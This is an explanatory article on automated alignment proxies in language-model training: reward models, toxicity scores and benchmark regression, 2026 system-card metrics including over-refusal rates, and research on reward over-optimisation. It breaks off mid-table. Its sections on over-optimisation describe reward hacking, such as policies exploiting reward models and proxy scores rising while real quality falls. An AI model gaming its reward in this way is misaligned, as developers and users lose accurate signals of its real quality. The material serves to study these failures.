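# Automated proxies for alignment in language models: reward scores, toxicity classifiers and benchmark regression

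## What are the three automated scores, and what is each meant to stand for?

Preference tuning trains a language model on judgements about which of two answers is better. Before this stage, chatbot developers train a neural network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a vast body of text, and then usually fine-tune it on example answers that people have written. The model can then follow instructions, but some of its answers are still unhelpful, misleading or unsafe. More written examples only partly fix this, because qualities such as tact or harmlessness rarely come down to one correct answer, and people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives these reasons for adding a preference stage.

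A team that tunes a model this way has to check repeatedly during the run whether the model is improving. Reading its answers takes too long, so the team relies on scores that software can compute. Three became customary in the early 2020s. The score that a reward model, a second network trained to predict people's preferences, gives the answers stands in for their quality. The rate at which a toxicity classifier flags the text as rude or hateful stands in for harmlessness. The result on general tests such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, stands in for retained ability. No one can compute these three qualities directly.

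### From pairs of answers to a single number

Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public collection of people's feedback on several language models. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, adding that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The user preferred GPT-4's answer. The dataset stores the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one. These three texts don't show why the user chose as they did. They may have chosen GPT-4's answer because it had the right name, because it was cautious, or just because its wording was fuller and more polite.

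A reward model is trained on many thousands of such triples to take a prompt and an answer and return one number. To build one, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace the layer that outputs token probabilities with one that outputs a single value. In a model like LLaMA 7B, the new layer returns a weighted sum of 4,096 numbers that summarise the prompt and answer.

The link between that number and the human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the preferred answer, $y_l$ for the rejected one and $r$ for the reward. The formula gives the probability that a person prefers $y_w$:

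$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Only the gap between the two rewards matters. A gap of 0 means a coin toss, a gap of 1 means that people choose the higher-scored answer about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 raises this to 88%. Training adjusts the network so that the choices people actually made come out as likely as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

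$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the reward model scores the preferred answer 2 points higher than the other, the loss on that pair is 0.13. The loss rises to 0.69 if the scores are equal, and to 2.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 points lower. Confident mistakes therefore change the network's weights the most.

Two properties of this formula affect how developers can use the score. The first is that the score has no fixed zero point. Adding 10 to every reward leaves the gaps between rewards unchanged, so the loss stays the same. The added constant could even differ from prompt to prompt, since both answers in a pair always belong to the same prompt. A reward of 3.2 therefore means nothing by itself, and an average over one set of prompts is not comparable with an average over another set or with the output of another reward model. Developers can still compare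 two models' averages on the same prompts under the same reward model, because the unknown constants cancel.

The other property is that a small gap can mean either that two answers have nearly equal merit or that the people who judged them were sharply split. Suppose 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% prefer the other. The best-fitting gap is about 0.4, whether the majority prefers its answer strongly or weakly. Liu and colleagues stress that preference data is noisy and that annotators differ from one another, but the formula reduces all of this to one scale.

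### Pushing a model towards higher rewards

The policy is the language model being trained, and the reference model is the same model before preference tuning. The proxy reward is the reward model's score, which the team is optimising.

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to use a reward model. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. This doesn't change any weights, but each prompt takes n answers' worth of compute.

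Reinforcement learning moves the preference into the policy itself. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (for years most often PPO, proximal policy optimisation, which limits the size of each update) makes high-scoring answers more probable. Left alone, this process tends to go wrong. The reward model learned from a limited set of answers, and the policy can drift to strange text on which the reward is high for bad reasons. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drift, and the policy maximises

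$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model and $\tau$ a number that sets how heavily drift counts. Many papers write $\beta$ for $\tau$.

KL here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the reference model's:

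$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Take a prompt with only two possible answers, A and B, and a reference model that gives each half the time. If the tuned policy gives A 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. If the policy always gives A, the divergence is 0.69 nats. If the reference model gave A only 1% of the time and the policy gives it 99% of the time, the divergence is 4.5 nats. Because the divergence grows large when the policy favours answers that the reference model rarely produced, the penalty keeps the policy near text that the reference model was likely to produce. The divergence doesn't measure whether the policy's answers have become better or worse.

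The same toy case shows how the penalty trades reward against drift from the reference model. The reference model again gives A and B equally often, A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0, and $\tau$ is 0.5. A policy that matches the reference model scores 0.5. One that always gives A earns the full reward of 1 but loses 0.35 to the penalty, so it scores 0.65. The best possible policy gives A 88% of the time and scores 0.72. Halving $\tau$ moves the best policy closer to always giving A. Real answers run to hundreds of tokens, and there are too many possible answers to list, so software estimates the divergence by sampling answers from the policy and averaging the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities.

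Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the separate reward model. It starts from a known fact about the objective above: the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\tau}$ and rescales. Turned round, this says that an answer's reward equals $\tau \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses differences, so the constant drops out, and developers can train the policy straight on the preference pairs:

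$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(\tau \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \tau \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

DPO takes less compute and is more stable than reinforcement learning, and *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) notes reports that such direct methods work better in many cases. But a DPO run has no separate reward model, so a team that wants to monitor a reward score has to train a reward model or use someone else's.

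### What the scores replace, and why developers want them

The reward score stands in for answer quality, or more exactly for what the annotators who produced the preference data would have chosen. The proxy reward nearly always rises during reinforcement learning because training optimizes it. A held-out reward score is more informative. The term can mean either scoring answers to prompts the policy did not train on or scoring answers with a reward model not used in training. The first check can reveal that a policy has improved only on its training prompts, but it cannot reveal a flaw in the reward model, because the same flaw affects the scores on new prompts.

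Toxicity scores stand in for harmlessness. A classifier rates a passage from 0 to 1 according to how likely a reader is to find it toxic. The classifier is most often the Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that is due to close at the end of 2026. The passages are usually the model's continuations of prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a 2020 set of about 100,000 English sentence openings.

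Scores on general benchmarks such as MMLU are meant to show whether a model has kept its abilities after preference tuning. Tuning is not supposed to teach the model chemistry or law, so researchers run the same test before and after it and hope the score does not change. A fall in the score is called a benchmark regression, or an alignment tax when alignment training is the cause.

The case for all three scores is that they are cheaper, faster and more repeatable than human ratings. If a team saves fifty checkpoints (copies of the policy at successive points in training) and wants a thousand answers judged from each, human raters would need nearly 1,700 hours at two minutes an answer. A reward model or a classifier can do the same job in minutes or hours on hardware the team already has. It also applies the same standard throughout. Human raters tire, change their minds and leave, and a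 new group may differ from the old one by more than two neighbouring checkpoints do. A frozen scoring model gives the same text the same number, so if the average score changes between checkpoints, the cause is the policy's answers or chance in sampling them, not a change in the rater.

A score can be perfectly repeatable and still have little construct validity, the term in psychology and education for how well a score measures the concept it is said to measure. Each of the three scores has a different weakness. The reward model learned what annotators chose, which is not always what was true or useful. Toxicity classifiers rate offensive language, but a calm, polite paragraph can still help somebody do harm. An MMLU score comes from answering multiple-choice questions with four options, which few users ask a chatbot to do.

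Optimisation makes this worse because, according to Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. The proxy reward is the most exposed, since reinforcement learning optimises it directly, thousands of times in a run. The toxicity rate and the benchmark result are normally outside the training loop. They are optimised more slowly, when a team tries many versions of a model and keeps the one with the best numbers.

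### How the three came together in 2022

Two papers from 2022 did most to establish the practice. The earlier was OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Liu and colleagues credit it with the pipeline that became standard, in which a model is fine-tuned on demonstrations, a reward model is trained, and reinforcement learning follows. Its main result was that contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The automated scores were secondary. OpenAI used the reward model's score on validation prompts to choose among fine-tuned checkpoints, and used RealToxicityPrompts with the Perspective API to look for toxic output. It also ran a range of public language tests, and the tuned models scored lower on some of them than before tuning.

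Anthropic's paper on a helpful and harmless assistant followed within weeks. Crowdworkers talked to a model and marked which of two replies was more helpful. In a separate exercise, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and marked which reply was more harmful. The paper plotted reward against KL divergence over the course of training. It split the preference data in half to train two reward models, one for training the policy and the other for checking it. The paper also compared models' results on general tests, including MMLU, before and after tuning.

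Later teams could use these two papers as a template, and much of it was free to copy. RealToxicityPrompts and MMLU were public, the Perspective API cost nothing, and open reward models soon appeared. The human evaluation that supported the InstructGPT paper's main claim was harder to copy, but a small group that could not afford contractors could still report the three automated scores.

### What developers report in 2026

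Leading developers now publish a document with each new model, usually called a system card, that looks quite different. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, runs to more than 200 pages. Its table of contents has no entry for reward-model scores or RealToxicityPrompts, and MMLU appears only in translated form.

Reward models are still in use. Malik and colleagues list their uses as reinforcement learning, best-of-n sampling, filtering of training data and some versions of direct preference training, and Anthropic still engages crowdworkers for what it calls preference selection. But the score has little meaning outside the laboratory that produced it, because its zero point is arbitrary, outsiders do not have the reward model, and a high value shows mainly that the optimisation worked. Some training now uses other signals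 instead. Liu and colleagues describe reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code passes its tests, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the judgements in place of people.

Measures of what the model will help with have replaced the toxicity rate. Anthropic tests the model with harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages and reports the harmless response rate, the share of prompts on which the response did not facilitate the requested harm. It also reports the over-refusal rate, the share of acceptable requests on sensitive subjects that the model declined. Both rates are needed because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on harmlessness.

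| Model | Harmless responses, API | Harmless responses, claude.ai | Over-refusals, API | Over-refusals, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

The API columns show the model without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a product puts before every conversation. On claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site, the model has these instructions, and for Fable 5.1 they cut harmful responses from about one in 19 to about one in 200. A harmlessness figure therefore describes a model in a particular setting, which the old toxicity tables seldom specified. The grading is also stricter than a toxicity classifier's. In one scenario, the model refused to name an injection dose but explained how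 to inject more safely. Anthropic flagged responses of this type for their procedural detail, even though many discouraged drug use. A classifier that looks for insults and hate would probably not flag the tone of such an answer.

Single questions test only part of a model's behavior, so the card also includes long conversations in which another model, Claude Opus 4.6, plays a user with a persona, objectives and tactics written by Anthropic's policy experts. A rubric for each risk area determines whether the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. On suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 without a system prompt gave harmless answers to 99.3% of single risky requests but behaved appropriately in only 60% of the conversations, with a margin of 14 points either way. Anthropic warns against comparing these rates across risk areas because the rubrics differ. Its experts also read transcripts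 from each area and described what had changed since the previous model.

The format has not changed this autumn. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from 22 September, again reports the harmless response rate alongside over-refusal. The harmless response rate is slightly lower than Opus 5's, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. The November card for Fable and Mythos 5.2 still has a chapter on safeguards and harmlessness, according to the outline in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

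OpenAI has made the same shift, though it uses different names for its evaluations. The safety chapters of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) open with "safe completions", the company's term for answers that help as far as safety allows instead of refusing outright. They then cover jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training), health conversations, hallucinations in cases that users had flagged, and deception. No heading in the card's first nine chapters mentions a reward score, a toxicity classifier or MMLU. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, keeps the test of safe completions on challenging prompts and has a separate entry for a mental-health benchmark.

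General ability is the only area where an old score is still easy to find, and it is now used differently. Fable 5.1 scored 94.0% on Global MMLU, a version of the test in 42 languages, against 93.6% for Fable 5. Anthropic presents this as a measure of multilingual performance. The capabilities summary at the start of the chapter has no MMLU row and consists mostly of harder material: software engineering, command-line work, professional tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions on which the model scored 60.9% without tools. In OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026), capability tests also appear under headings for biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement risks, where a high score is a reason for more safeguards.

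These comparisons are between different released models, so they don't show what preference tuning did to either one. That would take a test of the same model before and after tuning, and such results are found in research papers. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) took seven open models of up to 80 billion parameters, trained them further on legal and medical data, by fine-tuning on examples and by DPO, and reported every result as a change from the starting model. Its suite draws on 28 benchmarks and produces 52 metrics. MMLU is still included, in a harder edition called MMLU-Pro and in a reworded one, but it is a small part of the suite. The other metrics revealed losses that MMLU-Pro alone would have missed. After legal training, one model gained 0.4% on MMLU-Pro while its multilingual robustness fell by 16.4%.

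Much of the newer testing depends on LLM judges, language models that a developer prompts to grade or compare answers. A reward model learns from preference pairs and returns only a number. An LLM judge follows written instructions, and can pick the best of several answers, rate one on a scale or go through a rubric point by point. A developer can change the standard by rewriting the prompt, without collecting new preference data. The two tools overlap, and Malik and colleagues score both kinds on one benchmark, asking each to find the single good answer among four. In the Fable 5.1 card, Claude Opus 4.8 grades the answers to HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with expert-written rubrics, and to a set of physics problems. The HealthBench score is 66.7%, or 60% after an adjustment that penalises wordy answers.

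An LLM judge is also an automated proxy, so its construct validity must be established too. Thede and colleagues use judges for 14 of their 52 metrics and compared ten judge models to see how much the choice mattered. The measured changes varied little between judges, with an average standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. This is good evidence that the results do not depend on the peculiarities of one judge, but weaker evidence that the judges are right, since language models that learned from similar text may well share the same mistakes. Only a comparison with human readers would reveal those mistakes.

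## Why can a reward score keep rising while answers get worse?

Every reward model overrates some answers and underrates others. A policy trained to score highly drops the underrated answers and produces more of the overrated ones. Early in training this does little harm, since most answers with higher scores are better. Once the policy has made the easy improvements, a growing part of each further rise in the score comes from the reward model's mistakes. Researchers call it over-optimisation when training continues to raise a proxy score after the true objective has stopped improving.

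By 2022, developers had often seen reward scores rise while answers got worse, but nobody had measured the effect carefully. The true objective was human approval, so plotting a precise curve would have required a great many human judgements at many points in many runs. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using a reward model in place of human judges.

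### A reward model in place of people

The gold reward is the score that an experiment treats as the truth. Gao and colleagues took theirs from the 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT. A policy wrote pairs of answers to InstructGPT prompts, and the researchers marked the answer with the higher gold reward as preferred, which gave them 100,000 synthetic comparisons. They held back a tenth for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

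They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored its answers with both the proxy and the gold model. To make the scores comparable, they set the reference model's average to 0 and measured gold reward in standard deviations. As optimisation went on, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first, then levelled off and fell.

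This pattern describes averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts can differ. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten answers to choose from, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which is right and had a gold reward of 0.48. With a hundred, it picked a sentence about a tornado, which had a gold reward of −0.34. With 30,000, it picked a sentence about a pothole, which had a gold reward of 0.55. The gold reward is only the score that the researchers chose to treat as true, and here it was higher for a wrong answer than for the right one.

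### The two curves

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, and the curves became simple when they used its square root, $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. For best-of-n sampling, the gold reward followed

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning it followed

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The number $\alpha$ determines the initial gain, and $\beta$ determines how strongly further optimisation reduces that gain. Each combination of method and proxy has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. This $\beta$ is not the weight on the KL penalty.

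For best-of-n, the divergence has an exact formula. Let $u$ be the share of the reference model's answers that score below a given answer. For a single random answer, every value of $u$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For the best of n answers the density is $n u^{n-1}$, because the other n − 1 must all score lower. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the winning answers gives

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

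Ten answers come to 1.4 nats, 1,000 to 5.9 and 60,000 to 10.0.

The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, reaches zero, at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. The gold reward there is $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives the peak's location, $\alpha/(2\beta)$, as the maximum score.) For example, if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak is at $d = 2$, or a KL of 4, which takes about 147 answers per prompt. The gain there is one standard deviation. At 60,000 answers per prompt, two-thirds of that gain would remain. The gain falls to zero at a KL of 16, which would take some 24 million answers per prompt. With these values, best-of-n would waste a lot of computing before it seriously reduced the gold reward.

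For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha - \beta - \beta \log d$, so the peak is at $d = \exp(\alpha/\beta - 1)$, with height $\beta d$. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the gold reward peaks at 7.4 nats and returns to its starting value at about 55. The peak's location is very sensitive to $\beta$ because of the exponential, and lowering $\beta$ to 0.4 moves it to 20 nats.

The researchers found both formulas by trying out curves, so successful predictions are stronger evidence than a good fit. They chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it predicted their later results up to n = 60,000 well. The reinforcement-learning formula is less certain because its slope is infinite at $d = 0$, which is implausible, although the alternatives they tried fitted and extrapolated worse. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward.

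A proof by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, helps explain why the square root of the divergence is the natural scale. They model the gold rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A standard inequality then implies that a policy $K$ nats from the reference model can gain at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$, for any positive $t$. The bound is tightest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. At 4 nats, even a policy with a perfect reward model could therefore gain at most about 2.8 standard deviations.

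### What moves the peak

Larger reward models were less prone to overoptimization. With the policy and data fixed, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the proxy's parameter count. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could hold $\alpha$ constant and let only $\beta$ fall as the proxy grew. Because these trends are smooth, a developer can forecast the peak for a large reward model from experiments with small ones.

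More preference data also helped, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same data four times made no difference to the gold reward, but four times as many fresh comparisons raised it substantially. Gao and colleagues could not find a clean law for the effect of data.

Aouad and colleagues proposed a formula for how the peak gold reward grows with the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as gold and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 answers. With M comparisons, this peak grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy, that formula explained 99.2% of the variation, against 57% for a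 straight line in M. Plain $\log M$ did almost as well, at 99.0%, though tests on the two larger proxies favoured the square root. Growth is very slow under either formula. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises by only 40%.

The theory combines the two limits and predicts that the achievable gain grows as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$. Comparisons give information only about the answers that appear in them, so beyond a certain divergence they cannot help improve the policy further. Under this theory, ten times as much data supports only about 2.3 nats more divergence. The experiments selected or reweighted sampled answers and did not train a policy, so nobody yet knows how well the rule applies to reinforcement learning.

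Policy size mattered less than one might expect when Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started from a higher level and gained less. The KL divergence at which gold reward peaked and the gap between proxy and gold reward were almost the same for both, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

In these experiments, policies trained with different KL penalties had the same gold reward at the same divergence from the reference model, so the penalty worked like stopping the run early. It also let the proxy reward climb higher at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues warn that these results may depend heavily on the training settings, but they set the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement-learning runs.

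Collecting fresh feedback during training is another option. Suppose a team covers the distance $d$ in k equal stages and trains a new reward model before each. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up, the formula for reinforcement learning gives a final gold reward of

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $d = 2.7$, one reward model yields a gain of 1.4 standard deviations, two yield 2.3, three 2.8 and four 3.2. Gao and colleagues did not test these assumptions, and the formula must fail once the stages become very short. The diminishing returns are consistent with the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), which describes repeated retraining as slowing over-optimisation, with each round gaining less than the last.

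### Why KL divergence cannot compare methods

For the same rise in gold reward, reinforcement learning produced a far larger KL divergence from the reference model than best-of-n did. The divergence was also larger when the gold reward began to fall. Best-of-n only chooses among answers that the reference model already gives, and its divergence grows with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the previous step's policy, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

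Much of that movement may be unrelated to quality. Suppose the reference model begins 1% of its answers with "Certainly", and the tuned policy begins all of them that way. This habit alone adds log 100, or 4.6 nats, of divergence, which is more than the distance to the peak in the best-of-n illustration above. Conversely, a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little divergence. A safe limit in nats for one method is therefore a poor guide to the safe limit for another.

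Reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling look much more alike in a plot of gold reward against proxy reward than in a plot of gold reward against KL divergence. In the first plot, reinforcement learning started with a wider gap between the two scores but reached a higher peak gold reward. KL divergence is still useful for tracking one method in one setting, where Gao and colleagues got clean, repeatable curves with it.

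### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided the effects behind Goodhart's law into four kinds: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Gao and colleagues used this scheme to interpret their curves.

The regressional kind comes from noise. Let the proxy be $X + Z$, where $X$ is the true quality and $Z$ is independent noise, both normally distributed with mean zero. If we select answers with a proxy reward of $c$, their expected quality is $c$ times the slope of the regression of $X$ on $X + Z$. That slope is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of $X + Z$. Since $Z$ is independent of $X$, the covariance is just the variance of $X$, and

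$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = c] = c \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

The true gain equals the proxy gain times the signal's share of the total variance. If quality has a variance of 3 and noise a variance of 1, a rise of 2 in the proxy brings a true gain of 1.5. The proxy overstates the improvement, but the multiplier is positive and does not change with $c$, so quality always rises with proxy reward, and this kind of noise can't make the curve turn down. Since the measured curves did turn down, either the noise distribution had a different shape or something else caused the decline.

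Gao and colleagues thought extremal effects were mainly responsible. Optimisation moves the policy towards answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, and the link between score and quality is weaker for those answers. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length long after it stops helping. On this explanation, $\beta$ measures how badly the reward model fails on unfamiliar answers, which fits the steady fall in $\beta$ as the proxy reward models grew.

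In causal Goodhart effects, the reward model relies on a feature that accompanies quality without producing it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative. When plotted, this would look much like the regressional effect, with quality improving less than the reward score suggests.

An adversarial effect requires a policy that actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues considered their GPT-3 models too weak to do this, and warned that their formulas might not hold for models that can.

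### When errors alone can cause a decline

Work published this autumn has explored the other possibility, that the noise has a different shape. A proxy can be wrong without causing any decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, a reward model that is off by the same amount on every answer. It still ranks all the answers correctly, so best-of-n works perfectly. The effect of errors depends on which answers they favour, especially which ones they give the highest scores. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out that with 64 answers to choose from, about half of winning answers come from the top 1% of the score distribution. A fault confined to that 1% hardly affects a reward model's average accuracy but can determine which answers users see.

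An extreme score can belong to a good answer with a moderate error in its favour or to a bad answer with a larger one. Gui and colleagues worked out which is more likely as n grows in best-of-n sampling, assuming that quality has upper and lower limits. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the larger error is so much rarer that the good answer becomes increasingly likely, and quality keeps improving. With Laplace errors, whose extremes are more common, the odds approach a fixed value and quality levels off. With even heavier tails, a huge error is hardly rarer than a slightly smaller one, so an extreme score carries almost no information about quality, and the quality of the chosen answer falls back to the average. These results assume that errors are equally variable for good and bad answers. If the scores of bad answers vary most, best-of-n can do worse than a random pick even with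 normal errors.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, put a number on this last case. They treat each answer as either correct or incorrect and let the scores of the two groups follow normal distributions with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$. If correct answers have the higher mean but incorrect ones are more variable, accuracy first rises with n and then falls. The best incorrect score catches up with the best correct score at about

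$$n^\star = e^{g^2/2}, \qquad g = \frac{\mu_c - \mu_w}{\sigma_w - \sigma_c}$$

If the means are 1 apart, the turning point comes at about 7 answers when the standard deviations differ by 0.5, and at nearly 3,000 when they differ by 0.25. So a modest difference between two reward models can determine whether a developer ever encounters the problem.

Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 answers per prompt. The top-scoring eighth of the answers were correct less often than average in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all on one programming test. On that test, accuracy with Eurus-RM-7B was highest when it chose between two answers and 5.9 percentage points lower when it chose among 32. With three other reward models, including the very large Nemotron-340B, the chosen answers were less accurate than random picks by 7.6 to 17.1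 points. Gui and colleagues also drew 256 answers to each of a set of maths problems and found no statistically clear decline in accuracy with four reward models that were given both the question and the answer.

Yano and colleagues had 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs in maths and programming. Across six reward models, correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more, which is the condition for accuracy to eventually fall as more answers are drawn. Accuracy did rise and then fall in some settings. Pool size probably explains much of the difference from studies with smaller pools, since a pool of 32 can't reveal a decline that starts at several hundred answers. Most users of best-of-n draw few enough answers to be safe with a decent reward model, though this is worth checking for programming.

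Yano and colleagues also propose a fix that needs no labelled answers. It fits two normal curves to the scores seen so far, treats the curve with the higher mean as the scores of correct answers, and stops sampling when it estimates that accuracy will start to fall. On problems where accuracy would have declined, this beat ordinary best-of-n and took fewer samples. The method relies on the reward model scoring correct answers higher than wrong ones on average.

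### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that DPO and similar methods have the same problem, even though they train the policy directly on preference pairs. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven strengths of the KL constraint. Their gold measure of quality was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

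For all three methods, this win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. Under loose constraints, the summaries were often best after only a quarter of the training data and got worse over the rest of the run. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the curves well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL, although a quadratic in $d$ did about equally well. A later paper, *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), describes this rise and fall as the common pattern for direct methods.

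This happens because the DPO loss doesn't limit how much probability a policy gives to answers nobody has judged. For example, a prompt might have three possible answers, A, B and C, which the reference model gives equally often. One annotator prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has judged C. The loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of A and B, and it is lowest when they are equal. It is therefore just as low for a policy that gives A and B 1% of the time each and C the other 98% as for one that gives A and B half the time each. Real preference data covers only a tiny fraction of possible answers. In a small simulation, Rafailov and colleagues saw all three methods shift probability to answers outside the data, while even the preferred answer became less likely.

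Rafailov and colleagues found that, among models of the same size, the quality of summaries, measured by win rate, had no clear relationship with the training loss or with how often the policy's implied rewards ranked the pairs correctly. These two measures give a team using DPO little warning that answers are getting worse. To decide when to stop training, the team has to judge samples of the output by some other means.

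### Does the result survive a better gold standard?

Gao and colleagues listed two weaknesses in their set-up. The gold model and the proxies were all GPT-3 reward models, so their errors may be correlated in a way that a person's and a model's are not. The experiment also did not model any difference between what annotators choose and what people want. Using GPT-4 as the judge fixes neither weakness, because the standard for a good answer still comes from a language model.

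Training runs with other kinds of reward have shown the same pattern. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on DeepSeek's reasoning model, reports that the policy exploited a reward model for helpfulness and became worse at complex reasoning tasks. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) replaces the learned score with a rubric, a list of criteria for an answer to meet. In its medical experiment, tested on the hard part of HealthBench, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. In the science experiment, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

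Mathematics allows a cleaner test, because software can compare the final answer with the known solution. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning against four reward models. One was the standard kind described earlier. Two others, InfoRM and GoalRM, were earlier attempts at more robust reward models. The fourth, CausalRM, was the team's own design, meant to separate the features that determine quality from irrelevant ones such as length. The team tested the results on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and the harder MATH.

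| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly, MATH | GSM8K accuracy after training | MATH accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 80.4% | 53.3% |
| Standard | 60.2% | 85.5% | 50.1% |
| InfoRM | 58.0% | 71.0% | 24.9% |
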